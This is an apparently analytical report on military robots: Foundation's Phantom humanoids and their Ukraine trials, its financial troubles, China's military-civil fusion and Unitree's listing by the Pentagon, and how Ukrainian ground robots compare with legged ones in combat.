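*Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) says Foundation's Pentagon contract reportedly came with its purchase of another company, Boardwalk Robotics, in 2024. If so, the military originally chose Boardwalk, and the contract is weaker evidence that it wanted the Phantom. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* makes the money sound like a new order, describing a single contract that Foundation had "recently secured" for robots that can breach enemy sites.

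The public record doesn't confirm Foundation's $24 million figure. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that federal records and outside experts contradict the company's claims about its contracts and battlefield deployments. The contract discrepancy could have an innocent explanation. Federal databases may list an inherited contract under the company that first won it, and a company may quote a contract's maximum value when the government has committed only part of it. Foundation may also have overstated its work. It could clear up most of the doubt by publishing the contract numbers. Until then, the $24 million is best treated as the company's own figure.

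Foundation's claims about the US Air Force do not show that the service has received a humanoid. The company says the Air Force is one of the services that fund its research, and its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has described talks with the Air Force, Navy, Army and Department of Homeland Security. The talks with Homeland Security concerned robots to patrol the Mexican border.

### The dispute over Eric Trump

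Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, has invested in Foundation and is its chief strategy adviser. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the company's contracts "corruption in plain sight", according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. Eric Trump has defended the work as a matter of national competition, telling Fox that "we have to win robotics in the United States of America". His argument is for American robots in general and doesn't address the conflict of interest.

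If the contracts came with Boardwalk in 2024, the military awarded them before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Eric Trump's position can't explain the original awards. It could still affect extensions, new contracts or the border talks, because the officials who decide on these know that the president's son stands to gain, even if he never contacts them. Testing Warren's charge fairly would require comparing the date and size of each award with the date Eric Trump joined the company, and checking whether competitors could bid.

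### Two Phantoms in Ukraine

Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026 to test them in logistics and reconnaissance. The company reported that the robots picked up supplies and delivered ammunition in the trials. Foundation called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, according to Particle News' summary *Startup says humanoid Phantom robots were piloted in Ukraine*, which also notes that there is little independent confirmation.

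Reports differ on how close the robots came to combat. Wilkins writes that they went to the front lines and reportedly carried out reconnaissance there. ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) describes a test with the Ukrainian military, and its main picture shows a Phantom MK-1 loading a mortar. A combat theatre also includes depots and roads far behind the front, where a robot can carry ammunition without coming under fire. There is no public evidence that either Phantom fired a weapon at anyone.

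The trials exposed three faults in the hardware:

- **Payload.** The MK-1 carries about 20 kg, less than some factory humanoids.
- **Water.** The robot has no waterproofing. In Ukraine, February brings snow and mud, so this alone would keep it indoors or on dry ground for much of the winter.
- **Battery.** Its short battery life rules out large-scale use, and a robot that stops halfway along a supply route leaves soldiers with the job of recovering it.

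Korabelov.info's *Phantom humanoids are being tested in Ukraine during the war* lists similar limits in payload, autonomy and resilience. The company's openness about these faults makes the trials more credible, since a company inventing a success story would be unlikely to say that its robot can't get wet. But the trials don't amount to a deployment, because the manufacturer supplied two prototypes to learn from them, and no Ukrainian unit is known to have kept one for regular work.

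### The Phantom MK2 and the unpaid staff

Foundation responded to the faults with a second model, the Phantom MK2, which it also planned to send to Ukraine. The company promised to double the payload, which would bring it to about 40 kg, still less than the figure Boston Dynamics gives for Atlas. Pathak has called the new Phantom the strongest humanoid in the world. He wanted US forces to use Foundation's technology within 12 to 18 months, on the front lines if necessary.

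The company had deployed around ten humanoids by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026). The Next Web reports that it aims to produce 50,000 by 2027, which is more humanoids than were shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

Foundation then ran out of money for wages. It paid its staff about two days late in August, after an investor lent it money, and missed its 30 October payroll, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). In November, employees learned that their health cover had ended retroactively to October, according to Faisal's *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (2026). Foundation blamed its payroll provider, Rippling, which gave a different account.

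The shortage led to a fight between the founders. Foundation had lent Pathak $4.6 million, which he used to buy a home, according to people familiar with the matter. Economy Media dates the loan to 2024 and Faisal (2026), in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit*, dates it to 2025, although both rely on CNBC. Co-founder Mike LeBlanc pressed Pathak to repay the money. Pathak fired him on 25 November, and LeBlanc sued Pathak and the company. By 8 December the founders were suing each other and employees were still waiting for back pay, according to Maxwell (2026), in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

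Pathak told employees in early November that the delay in funding was "a timing issue, not an existential one". He was counting on Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate, for the money. Base confirmed that it was considering an investment, reportedly of $150 million, but the deal had not closed by late November (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline*). On 7 December Foundation Future Industries announced two new directors. One represents its largest investor, and the other will oversee finance and look for a permanent finance chief.

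The cash trouble matters to the military claims because an army that adopts a robot needs spare parts, repairs and software updates for years, and a company that can't pay its engineers can't promise them. Even if Base's money arrives, Foundation will still have to fix the robot's faults and learn to build it in quantity before Pathak's deadline.

### Fedorov's six months

The boldest public goal for humanoids in combat comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister who built up the country's "Army of Drones". *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that he launched an "Army of Robots" on 26 September 2026 to take over the deadliest jobs at the front. Announcing it at a technology conference in Lviv, he called for a "new Manhattan Project" and played an AI-generated video of humanoid and crab-like robots crossing a barren front line.

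Fedorov wants "humanoid-like" robots on the battlefield within six months, or by late March 2027, and an assault without infantry within a year, according to *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* instead reports the first goal as having a humanoid kill a Russian soldier within six months.

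Achieving each of these goals would prove something different. One remotely controlled humanoid with a gun could meet the Jerusalem Post's version without replacing any soldiers. An assault without infantry would be a much greater military change, but it wouldn't require humanoids, since Ukraine already fields wheeled and tracked robots, some with machine guns. "Humanoid-like" is also vague enough that supporters could claim success with a machine that only partly resembles a person.

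Fedorov's record with drones is a reason to take the plan seriously. Ukraine has engineers close to the front and soldiers who can tell them within days what failed. But Fedorov no longer runs the defence ministry, so his deadline doesn't commit the army to buy or use anything. The engineers, start-ups and investors he plans to bring together would have about as long to produce a working robot as has passed since Foundation's prototypes showed their faults in Ukraine. A small number of humanoids in a trial near the front by March is plausible. Regular use by a combat unit would require robots that can work in mud and rain, and a maker that can replace lost ones.

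## Does a large civilian robot industry strengthen an army?

The PLA and the US Marines have both put weapons on robot dogs that Unitree sells to civilians. Some analysts go much further and argue that China's whole subsidised robot industry is a reserve for its armed forces. Public records show that Chinese military researchers can already get civilian robots. There is much less evidence that the PLA could make those robots reliable enough for war or use them in large numbers.

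### The claim in four steps

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and institutions between its civilian economy and its armed forces. A Pentagon statement quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes it as a way for the PLA to acquire technology from companies, universities and research programmes "that appear to be civilian entities".

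Sun and Nye apply the idea to robots most forcefully. They argue that a robot company can help the armed forces without meaning to, just by responding to subsidies and certificates, because some of the officials who hand these out also manage the defence industry. They conclude that every firm in the system is "by default, within organizational reach of the defense apparatus". If they are right, Chinese subsidies are building factories, parts suppliers and stocks of training data that the PLA can draw on at will.

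Four things would have to be true for this to make the PLA much stronger:

1. **Access.** The PLA can get the robots, parts, data and engineers it wants.
2. **Adaptation.** It can turn civilian robots into military equipment.
3. **Reliability.** The robots keep working in mud, heat and rain, and under fire.
4. **Scale.** Factories can supply enough of them, including during a war.

Most of the published evidence is about access.

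### Shared officials and a standards committee

Some Chinese officials are responsible for both civilian robots and weapons. Shan Zhongde is a vice minister at MIIT and directs the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which coordinates weapons research. In Beijing, Jiang Guangzhi heads both the city bureau that supports robot firms and the defence industry office.

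An official with both jobs knows which robot companies are good and can introduce them to a military laboratory. But MIIT oversees most of Chinese manufacturing, so this overlap gives the defence industry the same link to makers of washing machines. The overlap doesn't show that Shan or Jiang has passed a robot, a design or any data to the PLA.

The national committee that writes standards for humanoid robots brings the two sides into the same room. MIIT set it up in November 2025 with 65 members, according to Cheung (2025), in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*. Its vice chairs include Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, and Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot. Other members come from:

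- a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that supplies the PLA with electronic warfare and command systems
- three of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities closely tied to weapons research, and a fourth university that has worked on military drones
- Huawei, ZTE, SenseTime and a subsidiary of China Mobile, which are all subject to US restrictions or blacklists.

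Cheung expects the committee to make humanoids "dual-use by design". Its defence members could ask for features that soldiers need, such as secure communications and resistance to electronic interference. Cheung bases this prediction on the list of members and doesn't cite a standard that contains such a requirement. The electronics institute and the four universities hold five of the 65 seats, about 8%. A standard that required secure radio links would be weak evidence of military influence, because factories want them too. A requirement that only an army would need would be much stronger evidence.

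Cheung also treats a member from a disaster research institute as a representative of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, but the institute belongs to the civilian Ministry of Emergency Management. Still, a robot that can clear rubble when communications are down could also help soldiers in a ruined city.

Common standards could help the PLA even if no defence institute helped write them. If motors from several makers fit the same joint, a military workshop can repair a robot with whichever one it has.

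### Universities that buy Unitree robots

Kharon, an American company that researches sanctions and security risks, examined Chinese procurement records from 2018 to May 2025. It found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five of its university customers are on American or Canadian export control lists. A Chinese news outlet counted nearly 30 institutions that had bought Unitree products over five years, so about a quarter of them may hold such licences, although the two counts cover different periods.

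The clearest military link is at North University of China, which does weapons research for the PLA. In documents from December 2022, it said its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Most sales are harder to interpret. In March 2025, Tongji University bought $1.15 million worth of Unitree products, including ten humanoids, and said they were for research and student training. Tongji has also bid for PLA contracts. An ordinary engineering department could do both, and the records don't show what happened to the robots after delivery.

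Sun and Nye found a similar purchase by the astronautics school at Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons. In early 2026, the school spent RMB 209,000 on humanoid components, including 29 custom motors, powerful computing modules and "3D radar". Sun and Nye argue that these specifications exceed normal teaching needs and fit defence research. But 29 motors are about enough for one humanoid, and the radar may well be lidar, which is called "laser radar" in Chinese and is common on civilian robots. The parts seem to be for a single research robot. It could still be for military research, but the parts list isn't enough to tell.

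These records show only that institutions working for the PLA can buy the same robots as anyone else. Kharon says it remains unclear how the PLA got the robot dogs in its exercises. A university could have passed them on, or a unit could have bought them from a shop. Even if Unitree knows, it may not be free to say. China tightened its rules on publishing military information in March 2025, and Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that Unitree could not disclose details of the PLA's use without breaking the law.

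Saying that the PLA can use civilian robot technology "at will" is a much stronger claim than saying it has access. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence economy at the University of California San Diego, told Kharon that red tape, secrecy and the risk of foreign sanctions had limited cooperation between the PLA and private technology firms for years. He thinks Chinese leaders are now pushing harder for it. The PLA still advertises for humanoids through tenders, like an ordinary customer.

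War could change this, because China's mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian property. The US government can also order companies to put military contracts first, but China has many more robot factories to call on.

### Why the Pentagon listed Unitree

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. The list has nearly 200 entries, including the carmaker BYD and the online retailer Alibaba, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026).

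To qualify, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. The Pentagon must also establish at least one of the following:

- **Ties to the state or the armed forces.** This covers ownership, control, affiliation or acting as an agent. The other party can be the PLA, another security force, or a civilian body such as MIIT or SASAC. "Affiliated" means "in close formal or informal association".
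- **A role in military-civil fusion.** A company can qualify as a "contributor" to China's defence industry if, for example, it knowingly received state assistance through a programme related to military industrial planning.

The Pentagon used both routes for Unitree. Its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (Federal Register, 2026) states that SASAC indirectly owns Unitree and that the company is indirectly affiliated with SASAC. It also states that Unitree knowingly received assistance through its status as a "little giant".

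None of these grounds requires proof that Unitree sold anything to the PLA. SASAC oversees telephone companies and airlines as well as arms makers, and MIIT awards its certificate for filling gaps in civilian supply chains. The Pentagon could prove all three grounds without showing who uses Unitree's robots. The same notice alleges direct military ties for some other companies:

| Company | Main product | Alleged tie to armed forces | Other stated grounds |
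|---|---|---|---|
| Norinco | Weapons | PLA | SASAC ownership and control; SASTIND affiliation |
| RoboSense | Lidar sensors | PLA | None |
| DJI | Drones | People's Armed Police | SASAC and MIIT affiliation; state awards; location in or ties to a military-civil fusion zone |
| Unitree | Legged robots | None | Indirect SASAC ownership and affiliation; "little giant" status |
| JA Solar | Solar panels | None | "Little giant" and "single champion" status |

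The Pentagon's published reasons for listing Unitree are closer to its reasons for listing a solar panel maker than to its reasons for listing Norinco. The Pentagon also gives Congress a classified version of the list, so it may have unpublished evidence.

It has not named the shareholding behind the ownership claim either. One possible link is China Mobile, which SASAC owns. Kharon reports that China Mobile's investment arm joined a Unitree funding round in June 2025.

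### Would the grounds survive in court?

Three rulings from August 2026, all about other companies, suggest that the SASAC grounds are weaker than the "little giant" one.

The first concerns the drug research company WuXi AppTec. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the Pentagon had claimed that a state-linked fund owned 5.32% of WuXi, but WuXi shares actually made up 5.32% of the fund. The judge blocked the listing while the case continues. He doubted whether "indirect affiliation" fits the wording of the law, and cited an earlier ruling that ownership requires "some level of control". Unitree could use both points against the SASAC grounds.

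The second ruling, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), helps the Pentagon show that a company received state assistance. Garcia wrote for an appeals court that officials could reasonably infer that DJI received the tax breaks and subsidies that came with a state award. Unitree would find it even harder to deny assistance, because its prospectus lists grants and tax relief. But Garcia left open whether the Pentagon must also show that a company contributes to the defence industry in some further way. If it must, the "little giant" certificate may not be enough.

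In the third ruling, on a case brought by the lidar maker Hesai, the same appeals court held that the Pentagon must show a company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it (D.C. Circuit, 2026). DJI and Hesai remained on the list while their cases went back to lower courts, according to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026).

Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, told Todd that the Pentagon's reading of the law would cover essentially any technology company operating in China, even an American one. Tysse was arguing for a client, but his point has some support, since more than 1,600 other technology centres received the same state award as DJI. A listing based on such broad criteria is weaker evidence of any one company's military work.

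### What the listing does

The listing isn't a sanction, and American companies and consumers can still buy Unitree's robots. The National (2026) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans that same month to build research robots with Unitree.

The main legal effects are on military buyers. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese* (2026), the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend a contract with Unitree or a company it controls since 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 it won't be able to buy Unitree's products through other suppliers either. Components are exempt, so a robot from another maker could still contain a Unitree motor.

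The listing can also lead to further restrictions. The president must report to Congress on whether listed companies belong on a separate Treasury list, which would bar Americans from trading their shares. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) advises exporters to check more carefully whether a listed customer is a military user.

Unitree says its robots are for civilian use and that it doesn't sell to China's military. It has signed a pledge not to arm its robots. These statements don't contradict the Pentagon's published grounds, since a company can have a state shareholder and a state certificate without any military customers.

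Some American critics claim more than the Pentagon has published. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) that the listed companies "are working with the Chinese military against our national interests". The published grounds for listing Unitree don't support that. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher restrictions, says in *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026) that Unitree acknowledged in its stock market filings that it received money from "PLA-connected programs". That would be important evidence if the programmes belonged to the PLA, but FDD doesn't name them, and the phrase could refer to MIIT schemes that thousands of civilian firms use.

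### From American laboratories to Unitree

Military research can also strengthen a civilian industry, even one in a rival country. Martina traces the design of Unitree's robot dogs to work the US Army paid for.

Between 2010 and 2020, the Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to improve robots. In 2016, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearbox from a walking robot and put motors in its legs, so it could better sense and respond to the ground. They built on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had funded. In 2019, MIT presented the Mini Cheetah, a small, strong robot dog that could do backflips.

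The researchers published their results openly. Ben Katz, who helped develop the Mini Cheetah, described its actuators in a master's thesis, and within six months he found Chinese copies for sale online. Wang Xingxing had already studied the earlier American work, and his 2016 thesis at Shanghai University cited the MIT laboratory and an Army-funded Pennsylvania paper. He listed defence among the possible uses of his findings, along with security, family and education.

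Katz says the dimensions of Unitree's Go series match the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says it developed its motors, gearboxes and controllers independently. Some of the American witnesses have a stake in the story, especially Gavin Kenneally, who worked on the Pennsylvania robot and founded Unitree's competitor Ghost Robotics. But Wang's citations support their account of the influence. Joao Ramos, another former MIT researcher, says Unitree copied the robot's shape and structure but did its own engineering for mass production.

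Martina says Unitree did nothing underhand. None of the American researchers interviewed wanted such work kept secret, and the Army laboratory defends publication as important to scientific progress.

This history weakens the idea that military-civil fusion explains how technology moves between soldiers and civilians. US military money helped the Chinese company Unitree make a popular robot dog, and both the PLA and the US Marines later put weapons on Unitree's products. No Chinese official had to order any of this. The history also shows that access to research is of little use without factories, since the US Army had the research first but later obtained a waiver to buy Unitree's robots.

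### Adaptation and reliability

Attaching a weapon to a robot dog is easy. In July 2025, a vocational college in Chongqing posted about a military training exercise in which one Unitree robot dog carried a rifle and another fired a rocket across an athletics field. Students, teachers and a military training team developed the demonstration together, according to state media reports cited by Kharon. A PLA video from April 2025 shows a robot dog with the Unitree Go2 logo firing a rifle at a target.

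Making an armed robot dog a dependable weapon is harder than arming it. The robot needs a radio link that an enemy can't easily jam, a mount that stays on target while the legs move, and software that copes with recoil. The maker's engineers understand the control software best, so their help would make a large difference. There is no public evidence that Unitree's engineers have given the PLA that help.

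Adapting humanoids is harder still because a soldier's tasks are less like civilian work. The PLA has budgeted for its own terrain data, which suggests that civilian training data doesn't cover all of those tasks. For example, a model trained to fold towels may help a robot handle other soft objects, but it won't enable the robot to cross a trench.

Unitree's customers are mainly researchers, students and hobbyists, who can pick up a robot when it falls and recharge it indoors, so most of them don't need one that can survive a war.

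Ghost's robot dogs for harsh conditions cost much more than even Unitree's larger models. Ruggedness and Ghost's low production volume may each explain part of the difference.

Robots are most likely to become more reliable through sales to industrial customers. Robots that inspect tunnels or fight fires need protection from water, dust and heat, and the PLA could benefit from that protection without paying to develop it. A larger industry also finds faults sooner, because thousands of owners break robots in different ways. There are no public figures on how often Chinese robots fail in military exercises.

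### What scale would add

The biggest military benefit of a civilian industry may be scale. Unitree's cheapest Go2 costs $1,600, so 10,000 of them would cost $16 million, while the same number of Ghost's Vision 60s would cost at least $1.65 billion. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Unitree's peak production rate is 200 a day, so it could build 10,000 Go2s in 50 days at that rate.

The calculation shows how quickly an army could get small robots, but it overstates their military value. A Go2 can't do most of what a Vision 60 can. An army would also need radios, spare batteries and people to operate and repair 10,000 machines. A factory that makes light robot dogs would need time to switch to a heavier model.

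A war could also disrupt production. Kharon reports that China still relies on foreign suppliers for some important robot components, including AI chips. A blockade or export ban could therefore slow production of the most capable robots first, since simple remote-controlled ones might need few advanced chips.

The PLA could gain from the humanoid industry without using humanoids, because the parts may matter more than the complete robots. Motors, batteries and sensors developed for humanoids could go into other military machines, including drones and wheeled vehicles. A strong parts industry also gives China leverage over its competitors. Ghost moved its motor supply from China to South Korea two years ago but still struggles to avoid Chinese magnets.

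It is unclear how much of this scale comes from subsidies. Unitree's recent grants and tax relief are small compared with its revenue, but Kharon cites a Chinese government document that credits emergency funding with bringing the company "back to life" when it faced collapse in 2017. Officials have a reason to exaggerate their role, but if the account is right, a modest sum in 2017 did more for China's robot industry than much larger sums later.

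### Lessons from small drones

Small drones show that a civilian product can become important in war even if its maker objects. The Chinese company DJI had about 90% of the world's consumer drone market and nearly 70% of the whole drone sector, according to 2025 testimony cited by Garcia. DJI forbids the use of its drones in combat, but *DJI loses lawsuit over classification as Chinese military company* (Ha, 2025) reports that a federal judge, Paul Friedman, pointed to modified DJI drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. He called DJI's policies on military use "irrelevant" because they didn't change what people could do and had done with its technology.

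The appeals court later reversed Friedman's finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, because Friedman had relied on reasons that the Pentagon hadn't publicly given. The judges did not reject the evidence that soldiers use DJI drones.

Experience with drones supports the claim that a large civilian robot industry can strengthen an army. A company's policy against military use does little to keep soldiers from using its product once it is on general sale, and a large consumer market can make a machine cheap enough for soldiers to lose. Unitree's Go2 robot dog is already that cheap, but most humanoids aren't.

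The comparison with consumer drones fails because legged robots are less useful to soldiers. A consumer drone was useful immediately because it could show soldiers what was behind the next hill, while a robot dog shows them only what is in front of it, from about knee height. A drone also flies over the mud, wire and rubble that a legged robot has to cross. Armies adopted small drones because they quickly proved useful in combat, which legged robots have not yet done.

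China's civilian drone industry helped any army that could get its products, including both Russia's and Ukraine's. The same could happen with robot dogs, as the US Marines' robot dog with a rocket launcher suggests. China would gain a lasting advantage only if it kept the best models or parts for itself, or could replace losses faster than its opponents.

### What is shown and what is inferred

China's civilian robot industry already helps the PLA a little. It supplies cheap robot dogs that soldiers can arm and test, and universities that do defence work can buy its humanoids for research. The evidence comes from procurement records and footage and doesn't depend on what Chinese officials intend.

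The claim that the PLA can draw on the whole industry at will is inferred from officials' job titles, committee seats and certificates. It is plausible, particularly in a long war, but nobody has shown it happening. A repeat PLA order from a civilian maker, or a military model built on a civilian production line, would be much stronger evidence than more shared committee seats. Without results from the field, the industry's size indicates what the PLA might be able to buy, but little about how well it would fight.

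## Would legged robots be useful in combat?

Legged robots could help an army inside buildings, tunnels and ships, which have stairs, ladders and narrow doors. For most of the work ground robots do in war today, wheeled and tracked robots are cheaper, carry more and are easier to repair. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, which relies on unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) for much of its front-line supply.

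### Ukraine's ground robots

*Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukrainian unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, or about 1,000 a day, up from 7,511 in January. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 UGVs to front-line units in 2025, compared with 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

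Aerial drones explain the growth. Russian forces can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 km of the front, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), so trucks can no longer drive up to the trenches.

Until May, the number of robot missions rose because more units took part. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* gives about 7,500 missions by 117 units for January and 14,000 missions by 230 units for May, a little over 60 per unit in both months. Units earn points for each logged mission and can spend them on equipment, so some of the new units may have been making these trips already and only started logging them.

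Most ground-robot missions in Ukraine are supply runs, with loads that ArmyInform's *Machines Instead of People* (2026) puts at 200 to 300 kg. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat.

Armed UGVs have had some successes. One with a heavy machine gun held a section of the front for 45 days in late 2025, its commander confirmed to the Kyiv Post. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so it still depended on people. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, without needing legged ones. This was a small version of the assault without infantry that Fedorov promised five months later.

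A larger attack failed. Russian sources described 28 armed UGVs advancing near Lyman with grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated them.

Losses vary enormously between units. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. An officer told LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026) that losing 30 a month is a good result for a brigade that keeps its supplies moving. Korshak's *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots* describes a visit to a well-supported unit where losing even one was a big deal and didn't happen every week. Another officer told the Lowy Institute,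 an Australian think tank, that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. The main cause of losses is first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by video.

Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* reports that a robot typically lasts seven to eight trips. If that held across the army, October's missions would have used up about 4,200 robots, roughly a month's supply under Ukraine's 2026 target of 50,000. Deliveries were far behind that target in the spring, so the average robot may last longer.

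Russia uses UGVs too, on a smaller scale. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two counts presumably use different definitions.

The benefit to soldiers is also uncertain. The Modern War Institute writes that robots have cut Ukrainian casualties by up to 30%. Bidochko attributes that figure to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use could achieve, so it is probably a forecast rather than a measured result.

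There is very little evidence on how robot dogs have fared. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* says four-legged robots succeed on the battlefield, as wheeled and tracked ones do, but gives no missions or losses for them. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) doesn't include robot dogs among the main types of UGV in Ukraine. Some units may use a few for scouting. If robot dogs were nearly as useful as UGVs, Ukraine's more than 200 manufacturers would probably be building them in large numbers.

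### How the machines compare

The table uses Foundation's Phantom MK-1 as its humanoid because it is the only one that has been trialled in Ukraine. TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025) gives its load, and Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* gives the running time Foundation wants from the next model.

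| Machine | Load | Endurance | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom MK-1 humanoid | Just over 20 kg | Short; target of 6 hours for the next model | About $150,000 | TechCentral.ie, Open Magazine, Robot Today |
| Large quadruped | 40 kg (Unitree B2) | 3 hours' walking (Vision 60) | Under $100,000 (Unitree B series) to $165,000 (Vision 60) | Knuhtsen and colleagues, Robot Today, Martina |
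| Supply UGV | 200–300 kg | Up to 80 km unloaded | $15,800–18,400 | ArmyInform, Korshak, Robot Today |
| Small aerial drone | Far less than a UGV | 30–45 minutes | About $2,000 | Modern War Institute, Knuhtsen and colleagues, Robot Today |

UGV prices vary with equipment. Korshak and the Kyiv Post heard prices of $22,000 to $25,000 for a base model. Kostiuk and colleagues give an average of $700,000, far above the prices in their own table. They probably mean hryvnias, Ukraine's currency, which would make the average about $16,800.

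Supply routes now cross 15 to 20 km of ground that drones can reach. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that quadrupeds work at 0.75 to 1 metre a second (2.7 to 3.6 km/h). A Vision 60 that walked at 1 metre a second for its full three hours would cover only 10.8 km, too little to complete the trip. UGVs can travel at 10 to 15 km/h, although bad ground slows them. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, one took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from 12 km away.

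**Noise and heat.** Electric UGVs are quieter than cars and raise less dust, which is one reason medics like them. Electric legged robots have no obvious advantage over these UGVs. Motors and batteries of every type show up on thermal cameras.

Mud, mines and rough ground damage the tracks and motors of ground robots, so Ukrainian brigades keep repair workshops of ten to twelve people close to the front. Soldiers still describe the shortage of spare parts as critical. Legged robots have many joints that can break, and a humanoid can't walk back for repairs if a knee fails.

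Quadrupeds can climb stairs, step across gaps of about 30 cm and turn in narrow corridors. Some tracked robots can climb stairs too, but they may topple. Tracked robots could do better on soft ground, because tracks spread a robot's weight over a larger area than feet do. Aerial drones avoid the ground, but turbulence near walls and ceilings can make them crash.

**Jamming.** Ukrainian units control most UGVs through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Korshak's hosts called it extremely resilient, but Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers that flood Starlink's frequencies. Leaves can also block the signal. Jammers don't affect fibre-optic cables, but the cables snag and break, and Korshak's hosts had rejected them for ground robots.

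Legs don't solve any of this. A humanoid that lost its communications link would stay upright, because it balances with its own onboard computers, but unless it could act by itself it would stand there until a drone found it. Euromaidan Press is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that a weak link would be doubly bad for a two-legged robot that is trying to balance.

### The best case for legs and hands

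UGVs can already reach the entrance of practically any fighting position, according to a medical commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade. Legs and hands matter most past the entrance. Soldiers still have to clear buildings because a tracked vehicle can't go from room to room, open doors and deal with whatever is behind them.

Juo-Min Chou, the Taiwanese researcher who favours wheels for simple jobs, told Baptista that two hands and two feet could in theory combine "mobility, climbing and manipulation". That combination might be valuable on a ship, where a robot looking for a fire or a leak below deck would have to climb ladders, step over raised thresholds, open hatches and turn valves, all designed for people.

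In DefenseMirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*, Foundation co-founder Mike LeBlanc made a more ambitious case, arguing that humanoids could scout and resupply bunkers that drones can't reach, and eventually use "any weapon that a human can use". An army could then equip robots with rifles and tools it already owns. LeBlanc added that a humanlike heat signature could confuse the enemy, though a heated dummy would be a much cheaper way to do that.

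Robots with hands could also be useful well behind the front. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics want to automate the loading and unloading of UGVs. A humanoid could do that on a flat floor, next to a charger.

Armies have cheaper ways to solve some of these problems. The 3rd Assault Brigade is experimenting with a large UGV that carries one or two small explosive UGVs, which can enter bunkers too small for the large one. The same method could bring a robot dog to the foot of a staircase with a full battery. China has already shown robot dogs that a heavy drone drops on site. Soldiers can also change the ground. The head of a Ukrainian foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will need to be wider and smoother so that UGVs can use them.

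An army can't widen the stairs in a building that the enemy holds, however, so the case for legs is strongest there. But concrete, earth and steel block radio and satellite signals, so remote control also works worst in such places. A humanoid inside them would need either a cable that doesn't catch on the stairs or enough autonomy to finish its task without an operator.

### The best case against

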